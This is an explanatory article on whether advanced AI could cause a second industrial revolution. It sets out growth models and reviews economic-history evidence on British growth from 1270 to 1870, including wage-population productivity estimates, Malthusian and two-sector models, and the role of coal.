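# Advanced AI as a possible second industrial revolution: growth models and economic history

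## What economic growth is and what would count as a revolution

The Industrial Revolution changed Britain, between about 1750 and 1850, from an economy of farms and workshops to one of factories, coal and steam. Output per person had barely risen over the long run before then, but the leading economies have since grown richer in almost every decade. Some economists think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could bring another change of that size, because machines able to do most human work, including research, would remove a limit on growth. Others expect AI to resemble electricity or the computer, which changed daily life while incomes kept rising at the usual pace. Both groups base their arguments on economic history and on growth models, which are small systems of equations that relate what an economy produces to the people, machines and knowledge it uses.

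### Output and what goes into it

Output is the value of all the goods and services that an economy produces in a year, corrected for inflation. For a country, it is usually measured as gross domestic product (GDP). Output per person is output divided by population, and it is closer to what people live on. A growth rate is the yearly percentage rise in either quantity. If the population grows by 1 percent in a year and output per person grows by 2 percent, total output grows by about 3 percent, so a forecast about AI and growth is hard to interpret unless the forecaster says which quantity it refers to.

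Inputs to production include labour and capital. Capital is the machines, buildings, chips and robots that an economy produces and then uses to produce more. Investment turns part of this year's output into next year's capital, so a richer economy can have more capital, but it cannot produce more workers in the same way.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the output produced per unit of combined inputs (Syverson, *Understanding AI and Productivity*). Economists cannot observe it directly, so they calculate it as the part of output that the amounts of labour, capital and land do not explain. Suppose output grows by 3 percent in a year, hours worked by 1 percent and the capital stock by 3 percent. If labour earns 60 percent of income and capital 40 percent, the extra inputs account for 0.6 plus 1.2 percentage points of growth. The other 1.2 points are TFP growth, which includes the effects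 of better techniques and management as well as measurement errors. Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, is the simpler figure that newspapers report. The research organisation RAND splits labour productivity growth into better-skilled labour, more capital per worker, and TFP.

The labour share is the fraction of national income paid to workers, about 60 percent in the United States today. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) series gives a lower figure because it divides pay in private business outside farming by that sector's output, without first subtracting the wear and tear of machines. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* reports that the share on this measure was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. It was 63.9 percent in early 2000. Growth theorists long held that any model had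 to reproduce two regularities, a roughly constant labour share and a roughly constant growth rate of output per person. The recent figures cast some doubt on the first.

How much many new machines could add to output depends on how well they substitute for people. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which buyers increase their use of one input relative to another when its relative price falls by 1 percent. If they use 2 percent more, the elasticity is two. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek 2020), a survey of the models, gives left and right shoes as an example of zero elasticity, because people buy them in equal numbers however cheap left shoes become. The elasticity between food and other goods is below one, so people spent a smaller share of their income on food as it became plentiful. Factory goods replaced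 handmade goods easily, with an elasticity above one, so they took a larger share of spending as they became plentiful.

When the elasticity of substitution between two inputs is below one, a fixed supply of either limits output, however much the other grows. Suppose two inputs each earn half of all income, and the supply of one rises a hundredfold while the other stays fixed. With an elasticity of one half, output not quite doubles, and no further increase in that input could take it past double. With an elasticity of one, output rises tenfold, and with an elasticity of two, about thirtyfold. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in a rewritten version of the survey, put the elasticity between labour and capital today at one or less. Adding machines therefore cannot by itself keep output per person growing at a steady rate. Growth has had to come from technology that makes each hour of human work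 more productive.

### Levels and growth rates

Over time, small differences in growth rates lead to large differences in income. At 2 percent a year, income doubles in 35 years. At 4.7 percent it doubles in 15 years, and at 30 percent in under three. Growth of 16.6 percent a year would make income ten times larger in 15 years, while 2 percent growth would raise it by about a third. Syverson notes that US labour productivity grew by about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s and has grown by about 2.2 percent a year since the middle of 2022. If the faster pace lasted a decade, GDP per person would be 7 percent higher than otherwise.

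A new technology can raise the level of income without permanently raising its growth rate. If a tool lets every worker produce 20 percent more and firms take ten years to adopt it, annual growth in output per person rises from 2 percent to nearly 4 over that decade. Once every firm has the tool, growth returns to 2 percent, and income stays 20 percent above its old path. An observer in the fifth year could easily mistake the faster growth for a permanent change.

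*The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) singles out two types of technology whose effects take longer to fade. General purpose technologies, such as steam or electricity, spread across most industries and keep improving for decades. Inventions in the method of invention make research more productive. Whether AI belongs to either type matters more for long-run growth than how much time it saves an office worker this year.

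### Three shapes of growth

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so that each doubling takes the same time. In accelerating growth the percentage rate itself rises, and each doubling takes less time than the last. One equation can produce both:

dy/dt = y^(1+e)

Here y is income and dy/dt is the speed at which it rises. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, which is y^e. If e is zero, y^e always equals one, so the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If e is above zero, the growth rate rises with income, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. The table shows how many years each doubling takes, with the unit of time chosen so that the first doubling takes 35 years in every column.

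| Doubling of income | e = 0 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Second | 35 | 24.7 | 17.5 |
| Third | 35 | 17.5 | 8.8 |
| Fourth | 35 | 12.4 | 4.4 |
| Fifth | 35 | 8.8 | 2.2 |
| All later doublings included | no limit | about 120 | 70 |

When e equals one, the growth rate doubles every time income doubles, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 35 years, the next takes 17.5, the one after that 8.75, and so on, and the total never passes 70 years. Infinitely many doublings fit into those 70 years, so output in the equation becomes infinite at that date, which is called a mathematical singularity. A real economy cannot produce an infinite amount of anything, so the model must fail at some earlier point. Trammell and Korinek add that exponential growth cannot physically continue forever either. They take seriously the possibility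 that an economy follows one of these curves for a time, until it runs into a limiting factor, meaning an input such as land or energy that nobody can increase at will and whose scarcity holds back output.

The date of the singularity is very sensitive to e. If e is 0.01 and the initial doubling time is still 35 years, the singularity is about 5,000 years away, and for centuries the curve would be hard to tell from exponential growth. If e is below zero, growth slows down. Growth is perfectly steady only if e is exactly zero, which is awkward for theorists because the leading economies have grown steadily for more than a century. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report on whether such growth could arrive by 2100, Davidson (2021) argues that many models of steady growth depend on an exact value of this kind and offer no good reason for it.

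Growth can also accelerate without limit but never reach a singularity. Trammell and Korinek describe robots that build more robots while their design keeps improving, so that their number doubles in the first year, triples in the second, and so on. After ten years there would be about 40 million times as many robots as at the start, but the number would be finite then and at every later date.

"Explosive growth" is a looser term for a growth rate, usually an increase in world output of about 20 to 30 percent a year or more, roughly ten times today's rate. Davidson sets the threshold at 30 percent. Explosive growth need not keep accelerating, since an economy could reach that rate and then hold it.

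### Three senses of "revolution"

Historians already use "Second Industrial Revolution" for the spread of steel, electricity and the combustion engine in the late 19th century. In debates about AI, people compare it with the first Industrial Revolution, and they can mean quite different things by the comparison.

One meaning of "revolution" is a lasting rise in the growth rate. Trammell and Korinek's example is the Industrial Revolution, which took the growth rate of the world economy from near zero to something over 2 percent a year. Neither electricity nor the computer passes this demanding test. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that US income per person has grown at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Jones writes that Thomas Edison was still experimenting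 with electric light in the 1870s, and that fifty years later electricity had transformed both factories and city life. The growth rate was about the same at the end of those fifty years as at the start. Halperin plots the same series in *Macrohistory in Six Facts* and finds that it stayed on one trend through the arrival of running water, cars, computers and the web, with the Great Depression visible as a temporary dip.

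Computers produced a productivity boom. Syverson puts US labour productivity growth at nearly 3 percent a year between 1995 and 2004, and in the 2010s it was about half that. Over a longer period, the boom makes little difference to the average. Productivity has grown by 2.1 percent a year since the end of 2019, the same as the average since 1947, according to Quartz (2026). Meanwhile, the number of transistors in a desktop computer rose by a factor of about 100 million.

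Growth might have slowed without these inventions, so the flat trend does not prove that they had no effect on it. Jones raises this possibility and suggests that AI may be the next great idea in the series, keeping growth at 2 percent for a while longer. We cannot tell from the historical record whether this is right, because no one can observe a 20th century without electricity. The record does show that a technology can change how almost everyone lives while the growth rate stays the same.

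In a second sense, a revolution is a change in which input limits output. In farming societies that input was mainly land, whereas in modern economies it is human labour and skill, since firms can buy more machines but the supply of people grows slowly whatever firms do. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, describe a transition of this kind, from an economy in which human intelligence is the bottleneck to one in which intelligence is abundant and easy to reproduce. Such a change might raise the growth rate a great deal, or very little if another scarce input, such as energy or the time that physical experiments take, soon became the bottleneck.

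"Revolution" can also refer to a change in how people work and who is paid. The Industrial Revolution moved work from homes and fields into factories. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) cites the economic historian Robert Allen's finding that output per worker rose early in the period while real wages stagnated, and that wages kept pace with productivity only after the middle of the 19th century. A revolution in this sense can happen at an ordinary growth rate. For example, machines could take over half of all jobs while output per person kept rising at 2 percent a year.

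### Who makes the comparison

Much of the literature uses the term "transformative AI" to make the comparison. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it in 2016 as AI that causes a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, object that this leaves open what "comparable" means. They distinguish technologies that transform a single domain, as nuclear weapons transformed war, from general purpose technologies such as electricity, and rank the agricultural and industrial revolutions above both.

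Later definitions put numbers on the idea, but the numbers vary widely. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, used the term for AI that drives growth of world output to about 20 to 30 percent a year. In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal set a much lower threshold of TFP growth at least three to five times its historical average, as quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025). US TFP growth has averaged roughly 1 percent a year in recent decades, so 3 to 5 percent would be enough. An AI boom could easily exceed that threshold and still fall far short of Cotra's. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) defines transformative AI by ability rather than growth, as software that lets machines perform every economically valuable task better than humans. Whether such software would speed up growth is a separate question that requires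 a growth model to answer.

The most prominent recent comparison of AI to the Industrial Revolution is a short statement signed by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, on July 13, 2026. Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The signatories write that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years, and that this could drive a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution" in far less time. They call for research and for institutions that steer AI towards complementing human workers. Nearly 2,000 people had signed two days later, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

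The statement gives no growth rate or probability, and its main verbs are "may" and "could". *‘We are driving in the fog’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) stresses that the statement is not a set of predictions. The effects the statement lists are job displacement and higher living standards, so it is closest to the sense of revolution that concerns work and pay. That helps to explain how Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate who has long doubted large productivity claims for AI, could sign it. He said he signed because AI needs to be redirected to benefit workers and society. The signatures are therefore good evidence that many economists take the possibility of a very large disruption seriously, but weak evidence about how fast output will grow. Some signatories also have a stake in the industry. Korinek is on leave at the AI company Anthropic, and the chief economists of Anthropic and OpenAI both signed.

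The economist John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution attacked the call to act, accepting that AI might have big effects but arguing that policymakers would be steering it before they had any idea what they were doing. Cochrane was glad that nobody had tried to steer the development of the steam engine. Korinek's answer to that kind of objection, given when the statement came out, is that AI may leave societies only a few years to adapt, whereas steam, electricity and computers each gave them decades.

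## How much growth changed in the Industrial Revolution

No government office measured national output in the 18th century, so economists have had to reconstruct British growth before about 1850 from tax records, farm accounts, wages and prices. Their estimates have changed a great deal since the 1960s. In the newer ones, growth starts earlier and speeds up more slowly.

### From take-off to slow acceleration

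The older view was that growth rose suddenly. Around 1960 the American economist W. W. Rostow popularised the term "take-off" for this rise, and the national accounts that Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published in 1962 seemed to support the view. Charles Feinstein's 1981 analysis of the sources of growth, which used their figures, put growth in total output at 1.1 percent a year before 1800 and 2.7 percent a year in the three decades after.

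In the 1980s and early 1990s, Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley argued that much of this was wrong. Deane and Cole had estimated incomes in money and converted them into real output with an unsuitable price index, which made growth in the early 19th century look too fast. The older indexes of industrial production gave too much weight to cotton and iron. Between 1770 and 1815 cotton output grew by about 2,200 percent and iron by 350 percent, while most other industries grew by 40 to 200 percent. One widely used index assumed that industries without records had grown like the average of the rest, which in effect doubled the weights of cotton and iron from 6 to 12 percent each. If all the other industries had doubled their output, total industrial output would have risen by about 240 percent with the lower weights and about 380 percent with the higher ones.

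*The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2019) compares estimates from the early 1980s with those possible with current data. The table shows annual percentage growth in total output and TFP.

| Period | Output, early 1980s | Output, revised | TFP, early 1980s | TFP, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1800–1830 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
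| 1830–1860 (revised: to 1856) | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 1856–1873 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

In the earlier estimates, output growth more than doubles around 1800 and then gradually declines. In the revised estimates, it rises over about seventy years, and TFP growth stays close to zero until 1830. Crafts finds this slow start less surprising than it may look, because the famous inventions affected only a small part of the economy at first and steam power took decades to matter.

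### Six centuries of output

If growth did not take off around 1800, it may have begun much earlier. Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2015), in *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870*, estimated annual GDP from 1270, for England alone until 1700 and for Great Britain after that. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, describes their method. For grain, they multiplied the acres under each crop by the yield per acre. The yields come from the accounts of medieval manors up to 1492, from inventories of farmers' goods at death between 1553 and 1720, and from farmers' account books after that. For industry, they used surviving evidence such as customs records of wool exports, lists of working blast furnaces and the number of book titles printed. Some of the series is guesswork. No farm records cover the years between 1492 and 1553, so they inferred farm output from prices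 and wages, and they assumed that housing and domestic service grew in line with population.

On these figures, output per person grew by 0.18 percent a year between the 1270s and 1700, enough to double it in four centuries. Between 1700 and 1870 it grew by 0.48 percent a year and doubled again in under 150 years. The rate rose from 0.19 percent in the first half of the 18th century to 0.44 percent in the second half, and to 0.74 percent in the first half of the 19th.

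Output per person had grown slightly faster than 0.74 percent a year in the decades after the Black Death, the plague that reached England in 1348, and faster still between the 1650s and 1700. But the population was falling in both periods, so each survivor had more land. In the first half of the 19th century, output per person rose even though the population grew by 1.34 percent a year. Broadberry also finds that bad years became rarer and milder. Medieval economies could grow for decades and then lose the gains, as Italy and Spain did, whereas Britain tended to keep them.

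Gregory Clark, an economic historian at the University of California, Davis, does not accept the medieval part of this series. In *Growth or stagnation?*, he points out that the series depends on a fourfold rise in farm output between 1270 and 1870, and argues that such a large rise would make the starting level impossibly low. In two of his tests, he checks whether the harvest of 1300 would have provided enough work for everyone then living on the land, and compares the value of what a farm worker produced with what the worker earned in a year. The second test depends on how many days a year people worked, which historians also dispute. The disagreement stems from an older conflict in the evidence, which Broadberry and colleagues described in a 2010 draft. Real wages suggest centuries of stagnation, while household wealth and the arrival of new products suggest slow improvement.

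### How wages and plague reveal productivity

In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) estimate productivity without measuring output. They rely mainly on two series, the daily wages of unskilled building workers and the size of the population, which they consider among the best-measured economic statistics over so long a period.

They start from a farming economy with a fixed amount of land. As the population grows, people plough poorer soil or crowd onto the same fields, and each extra worker adds less to the harvest. If employers pay workers what they add, wages fall as the population rises. The relation between the two is the labour demand curve:

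W = (1 − α) × A × (Z/L)^α

W is the real wage, L the amount of labour, Z the amount of land and A productivity. The exponent α measures how strongly the shortage of land holds back output. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line:

log W = constant − α log L + log A

Population growth moves the economy down this line. Productivity growth shifts the whole line up, so the same number of people earn more.

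When the three economists plot wages against population, the points for 1250 to 1600 lie close to a single line. Until 1300 the population grew and wages fell. Plague then halved the population by 1450, and wages rose sharply. Over the next 150 years the population recovered and wages fell again. In 1630 England had almost the same population and wages as in 1300. If productivity had grown in the meantime, wages would have been higher.

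To quantify this observation, the economists need the slope of the line. In ordinary times wages affect population as well as the reverse, because people who earn more may marry earlier and lose fewer children, so the slope of the plotted points could be misleading. The Black Death killed about a third of the population for reasons unrelated to wages, which makes it something like an experiment. Bouscasse and colleagues compare the 1340s with the 1360s, leaving out the 1350s because the Statute of Labourers of 1351 was meant to hold wages at pre-plague levels. The comparison gives a slope of 0.70, meaning that a 1 percent fall in population raised wages by about 0.7 percent. This estimate assumes that nothing else had a comparable effect on wages in those twenty years.

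Once the slope of the line relating wages to population is known, each pair of wage and population figures implies a level of productivity. Suppose the population grows by half and wages stay the same. If productivity hadn't changed, wages would have fallen by about 25 percent, so productivity must have risen by about 33 percent.

After 1630 the points leave the old line and move up and to the right. This simplest version of the method estimates no productivity growth before 1600, 4 percent a decade from 1600 to 1810, and 19 percent a decade after that. The probability it assigns to each possible starting date peaks at 1600 but has a long tail. Bouscasse and colleagues put the chance that growth began before 1640 at 60 percent, and before 1680 at 73 percent. Their fuller models give 1600 a higher probability.

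The date growth began helps rule out some explanations for it. One well-known account credits the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament and made property more secure from the Crown. But in the simple version of the estimates, productivity had already risen by 34 percent between 1600 and 1680, and it grew at nearly the same pace after 1688 as in the forty years before. The Revolution may have helped growth to last, but it came too late to have started it. The economists suggest earlier possible causes, including printing, the Reformation and overseas trade. London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670. Their method dates the change but can't show which of these caused it.

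### What happened to the jump after 1810

Productivity growth of 19 percent a decade would be a take-off, but some of that growth came from investment. The estimate falls to 16 percent when Bouscasse and colleagues add machines and buildings to the model, and to 5 percent when they also allow land to become less important in production.

Before steam, most energy came from working animals, human muscle and firewood, which, unlike coal, all took up fields or forests. According to figures from the historian E. A. Wrigley, which the working paper by Bouscasse and colleagues reproduces, energy use in England and Wales rose from 169 petajoules in 1700 to 1,835 in 1850. Coal's share rose from half to 92 percent over the same period.

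The economists use rents to measure land's declining role in production. England's population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860, and the capital stock grew quickly too. If production had still depended on land as much as before, so many people and machines competing for the same acres would have driven rents very high, but rents rose only modestly. From this the economists infer that α fell from 0.54 before the Industrial Revolution to 0.29 in 1860, meaning that 1 percent more land would have raised output by 0.54 percent at the earlier date and by 0.29 percent at the later one.

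With a smaller α, the labour demand curve is flatter, so population growth lowers wages less. In the model, much less productivity growth is then enough to explain why wages rose in the 19th century while the population grew so fast, and the estimate of productivity growth falls from 16 percent to 5 percent. The economists therefore attribute much of the faster output growth to the declining importance of land.

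The 5 percent understates technology's effect, because the steam engine was itself a new technology and the model counts most of its effect separately. Bouscasse and colleagues note that whether to call the change productivity growth or structural change depends on how detailed a model one uses. Both are relevant to how far invention changed the economy.

Their preferred estimates of productivity growth are therefore zero before 1600, 2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5 percent a decade from 1810 to 1860. At these rates, productivity rises 49 percent from 1600 to 1800 and another 22 percent over four decades of the faster growth, for a total of about 80 percent. The unrounded estimates are slightly higher, with productivity in 1850 exceeding its 1500 level by 96 percent in the working paper and 95 percent in the published article. England took about 250 years to double what it could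 produce from given inputs. Even the faster rate is only about half a percent a year, roughly half the recent American pace.

### How firm the numbers are

Every version of this research dates the start of growth to about 1600, but the estimated growth rates have changed. The abstract of the first version, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), gave 4 percent a decade up to 1810 and then a rapid acceleration. A later summary by Steinsson for the Hoover Institution gave 3 percent after 1600 and 4 percent between 1760 and 1860, which left almost no acceleration. In the final version, the 5 percent estimate has a statistical range of 3 to 8 percent. If people worked more days a year after 1600, as some evidence suggests, the final version's two rates become 3 and 6 percent.

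Robinson (2023), in *Discussion of “When did Growth Begin?”*, questions the assumption of competitive labour markets in a society just emerging from feudalism. If lords could force people to work for less than they produced, wages would be a poor guide to productivity. Bouscasse and colleagues answer that underpayment by a constant proportion would not affect their estimates of growth. But if the proportion changed, and workers gradually came to receive the full value of what they produced, their rising pay would look like rising productivity. A slow change would cause only a small error, but even a small error could matter when measured growth is 2 percent a decade.

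In Clark's own productivity series, by contrast, productivity in the mid-19th century is no higher than in the 15th, because a long decline before 1600 cancels the later growth. Clark calculated productivity from the prices of inputs, as a weighted average of real wages, land rents and the return on capital. The reasoning is that if all of these rise together, the economy must be getting more out of each input.

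The working paper traces part of the disagreement to an error in the better-known 2010 version of Clark's series, which makes productivity drop by more than a fifth between 1540 and 1550. Clark corrected the error in 2016. Another part comes from the weights, which Clark took from the start of each period, whereas Bouscasse and colleagues average the start and the end. The rest comes from the data. Medieval rents are very hard to measure, because what a tenant owed a feudal lord was seldom a simple market rent. Between 1250 and 1500, rents fall by 32 percent in Clark's 2010 data but rise by 45 percent in the 2016 data. To estimate labour's share of income, Clark also had to assume that everyone in work worked 300 days a year throughout the six centuries.

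There are good reasons to prefer the newer estimates. Robert Allen's separate figures for farming show TFP 162 percent higher in 1850 than in 1500, which is hard to reconcile with no growth in the whole economy. Clark himself, in *The Macroeconomic Aggregates for England* (2010), calls the very high medieval levels of output and efficiency a puzzle. In an earlier article, *The Long March of History* (2007), he had concluded from farm wages that efficiency did not grow from 1250 to 1600, which is what Bouscasse and colleagues find. That agreement is weaker support than it seems, since they took their wage data and their medieval population trend from Clark.

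Output data, which come from different sources, give better support. In Broadberry's breakdown of GDP growth, TFP falls slightly between the 1450s and the 1640s, then grows by 0.49 percent a year until the 1690s and by 0.31 percent a year until the 1830s. So the two methods both place the start of lasting productivity growth in the 17th century, even though they give different estimates of medieval incomes. Their results for the 19th century are further apart. Broadberry estimates that TFP grew by 0.36 percent a year from the 1830s to the 1860s, hardly faster than before, whereas Clark, in *The Industrial Revolution*, estimates that efficiency growth jumped from near zero to almost 1 percent a year within about fifty years of 1800.

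### In what sense it was a revolution

Even at its fastest, British growth was slow by modern standards. Crafts puts the Victorian peak at 2.38 percent a year for total output, between 1856 and 1873, a rate that doubles output in about 29 years. Between 1950 and 1973, British output grew by 3.36 percent a year. Rinehart (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Was Slower Than You Think*, compares Britain's strongest years with the United States since 2000, which has grown by an unremarkable 2.2 percent a year.

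Annual growth in total output rose almost tenfold, from an average of 0.22 percent between the 1270s and 1700, a period that includes the Black Death, to 2.08 percent in the first half of the 19th century. Explosive growth would be a similar multiple of today's rate. But the earlier rise took well over a century, with growth of 0.49 percent in the first half of the 18th century and 1.21 percent in the second. Faster population growth made up about 70 percent of the increase. Annual growth in output per person rose from 0.18 to 0.74 percent, and the higher rate would make someone about 45 percent better off after fifty years. People would have noticed that over a lifetime, though perhaps not from one year to the next.

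The case for calling this period a revolution is stronger if "revolution" means a change in which input limits output. Land's weight in production fell by almost half within a century, and energy use grew more than tenfold in 150 years by drawing on coal, which needed hardly any land. The earlier record contains no similar change, whichever GDP or productivity series one uses.

Much of the change in people's work came before the factories. Broadberry estimates that farming's share of the workforce fell from 58 percent in 1522 to 39 percent in 1700 and 24 percent in 1841, a larger drop before 1700 than after. Most of those who left farming before 1700 went into crafts and services that used hand tools, and industrial output per worker grew by only 0.07 percent a year between 1522 and 1700. With machines, it grew by 1.23 percent a year between 1801 and 1851, although wages took longer to rise.

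## How economies escaped the limits of land, and whether labour is the limit now

Before the Industrial Revolution, land was the scarce input that limited output. If England's workers, tools and animals had all doubled while its land stayed the same, output would have risen by only 38 percent, given the land weight of 0.54 that Bouscasse and colleagues estimate for the period. At their weight for 1860, 0.29, it would have risen by 64 percent. Economists have modelled how an economy escapes such a limit, and some writers on AI use the same reasoning to ask whether machines could now end the dependence on labour.

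### The Malthusian economy

In 1798, the English clergyman and economist Thomas Malthus described how land limits an economy. *Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil, 1997) reduces his theory to two parts. First, land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less to output than the last. Second, population rises and falls with income, because people who earn more marry earlier and lose fewer children, while people who earn less put off marriage or die of hunger and disease.

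In the labour demand curve from the previous section, W = (1 − α) × A × (Z/L)^α, W is the wage, A productivity, Z land and L labour. Suppose a better plough raises A by 10 percent. Wages also rise by 10 percent, and the population starts to grow. If α is 0.5, wages return to their old level once the population has grown by 21 percent. Total output has then also grown by 21 percent, so output per person is the same as before the plough. If productivity keeps growing at a rate g, the population grows at about g/α and wages do not rise.

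Better techniques should therefore make countries more crowded rather than richer. Galor and Weil give the example of China, where farmers got high yields from each acre but lived close to subsistence. In Ireland, the potato let the population grow greatly in the century before the Great Famine, but living standards did not improve.

Population responded only slowly to income, though. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that doubling real incomes in England raised population growth by just 3 to 6 percentage points a decade. After a plague, the population took more than a century to recover half its losses. Land did limit incomes, but wages could stay above subsistence for generations, and modest productivity growth could keep them there.

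### A technology that needs no land

Hansen and Prescott (1998), in *Malthus to Solow*, model the escape as a switch between two ways of making the same good. One resembles a family farm and uses capital (K), labour and land. The other resembles a factory and uses only capital and labour:

Y_farm = A_farm × K^φ × L^μ × Z^(1−φ−μ)

Y_factory = A_factory × K^θ × L^(1−θ)

Each exponent is the share of income that the input earns in that kind of production. Hansen and Prescott give labour 60 percent in both. On the farm, capital earns 10 percent and land 30 percent, and in the factory capital earns the remaining 40. Both kinds of productivity grow at constant rates from the start, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Factories open when

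A_factory > (r/θ)^θ × (W/(1−θ))^(1−θ)

Here r is the cost of renting a unit of capital. The right-hand side is what a factory with a productivity of one would pay in wages and rent to make one unit of output. A factory with productivity A_factory pays that cost divided by A_factory, so the condition means that a unit costs less to make than it sells for. As long as everyone farms, population growth cancels out each improvement in farming, and W and r stay constant. The right-hand side therefore stays constant too, and factory productivity will eventually exceed it at any positive growth rate, even if farm productivity grows faster.

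Suppose that factory productivity starts at one, must reach three before factories are profitable, and grows by 1.2 percent a year, roughly the rate that Hansen and Prescott use. Factory design then improves for 92 years before anyone builds a factory. Once factories become profitable, workers and capital start to move into them. In Hansen and Prescott's simulation, less than 1 percent of either remains on the farms after three generations, or about a century. Output per worker is flat until the switch, and then its growth rate rises until it settles near 2 percent a year. This abrupt change happens even though the underlying rates of technical progress stay constant.

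Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke (2025), in *On the Transition to Sustained Growth*, test a simpler version without capital. In their model, farming's share of employment falls by a constant percentage each year after the switch, so they can work back from recent figures to when it was last 100 percent. They get 1812 for the United Kingdom, 1875 for the United States and 1965 for India. Growth in output per person picked up after the British and American dates. But Broadberry puts farming's share of the British workforce at 39 percent in 1700, so most of the move off the land came before the switch in the model.

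Hansen and Prescott also don't explain where inventions come from. They assume that factory productivity grows for centuries before the first factory, which makes the escape from the limits of land inevitable. They suggest that institutions and policies may explain why the escape came first in England and not in China, where the stock of useful knowledge may have been larger. The value of American farmland fell from 88 percent of GDP in 1870 to 9 percent in 1990, as their model predicts, but any account in which industry outgrows farming would predict much the same.

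### Population, schooling and births

Galor and Weil try to explain the pace of technical progress and the eventual fall in births, both of which Hansen and Prescott take as given. In their model, a larger population speeds up progress because it produces more ideas and spreads them more quickly. More education also speeds up progress.

Progress then affects whether schooling is worthwhile. Children can learn what they need by watching their parents if methods of work never change, but when methods change quickly, what the parents know goes out of date and people who can judge a new method earn more. In the model, parents give their children no schooling until progress reaches a certain rate, and beyond that they give more the faster technology changes.

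More schooling means fewer births, because both take up parents' time. Once a family is safely above subsistence, the number of children per adult is

n = s / (b + c × e)

where s is the share of an adult's time that goes to children, b the time that any child takes, e the amount of schooling and c the time that each unit of schooling takes. Suppose that s is 15 percent and b is 10 percent. Without schooling each adult has 1.5 children, and the population grows by half in a generation. If schooling takes another 5 percent of an adult's time per child, each adult has one child and the population stops growing. In poorer families, adults must first work long enough to feed themselves. Higher income frees some of their time for children, so births rise with income as Malthus described.

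Together, these pieces produce a long stagnation that ends by itself. A small population invents slowly, and each invention lets the population grow a little. As the population grows, inventions come faster, until schooling becomes worthwhile. Schooling then speeds up progress, which raises the return to schooling further. Births still rise for a while because families are escaping subsistence. Later the cost of schooling outweighs this effect, births fall, and most of the growth in output raises income per person.

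British figures fit the later part of this story well. Average schooling in England and Wales rose from 2.3 years for people born in 1801–1805 to 5.2 years for those born in the 1850s and 9.1 years for those born around 1900. Births per thousand women of childbearing age fell from 154 in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the 20th century. The start of the Industrial Revolution is harder to explain this way, because output growth was already speeding up when the average child had only about two years of school. Galor and Weil accept that some of the period's technology reduced the need for skill. Population size doesn't explain why Britain industrialised first either, since China had many more people.

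The fall in births helps explain why labour is scarce today. Higher output in rich countries no longer leads to more workers, as it did in a Malthusian economy.

### Coal as a substitute for land

Real factories needed energy, and they could do without much land only because coal replaced wood and working animals. *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution* (Fernihough and O'Rourke, 2014) cites the historian E. A. Wrigley's estimates of the woodland needed without coal. Making 10,000 tons of iron with charcoal meant felling 100,000 acres. Replacing the coal mined in Britain in 1800 would have taken 15 million acres, about a quarter of the island, and by the 1820s it would have taken an area as large as the whole island. Britain produced 2.5 million tonnes of iron in 1850, twice what charcoal could have supported with half of the country under trees, according to the Economics Observatory's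 *What can we learn from the role of coal*.

Coal had long heated homes and workshops. The steam engine turned that heat into motion, so coal could also do the work of horses. Thomas Newcomen built an engine to pump water out of mines in 1712, but in 1800 steam supplied only 35,000 of the 170,000 horsepower installed in Britain. By 1870 it supplied about 90 percent. This long delay followed by a fairly quick spread resembles the switch in Hansen and Prescott's model, except that steam engines improved through use in the mines, while factory technology in the model improves before anyone uses it.

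To measure coal's effect on the size of cities, Fernihough and O'Rourke compared the populations of about 2,100 European cities between 1300 and 1900 with each city's distance from the nearest coalfield. Being near coal made no difference to a city's size before the Industrial Revolution but a large difference afterwards. People might have looked for coal mainly near growing cities, which would produce the same pattern. Fernihough and O'Rourke therefore repeated the test with distance from Carboniferous rocks, which often contain coal and whose location no city could have influenced, and found the same result. They attribute about 60 percent of the growth of European cities between 1750 and 1900 to the new uses of coal.

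The comparison is good evidence that coal affected where industry grew, but weaker evidence about its effect on total growth, since a city on a coalfield may have attracted people and firms that would otherwise have prospered elsewhere. Fernihough and O'Rourke have no figures for city incomes and accept that some readers will not see their study as a direct test of coal's effect on growth.

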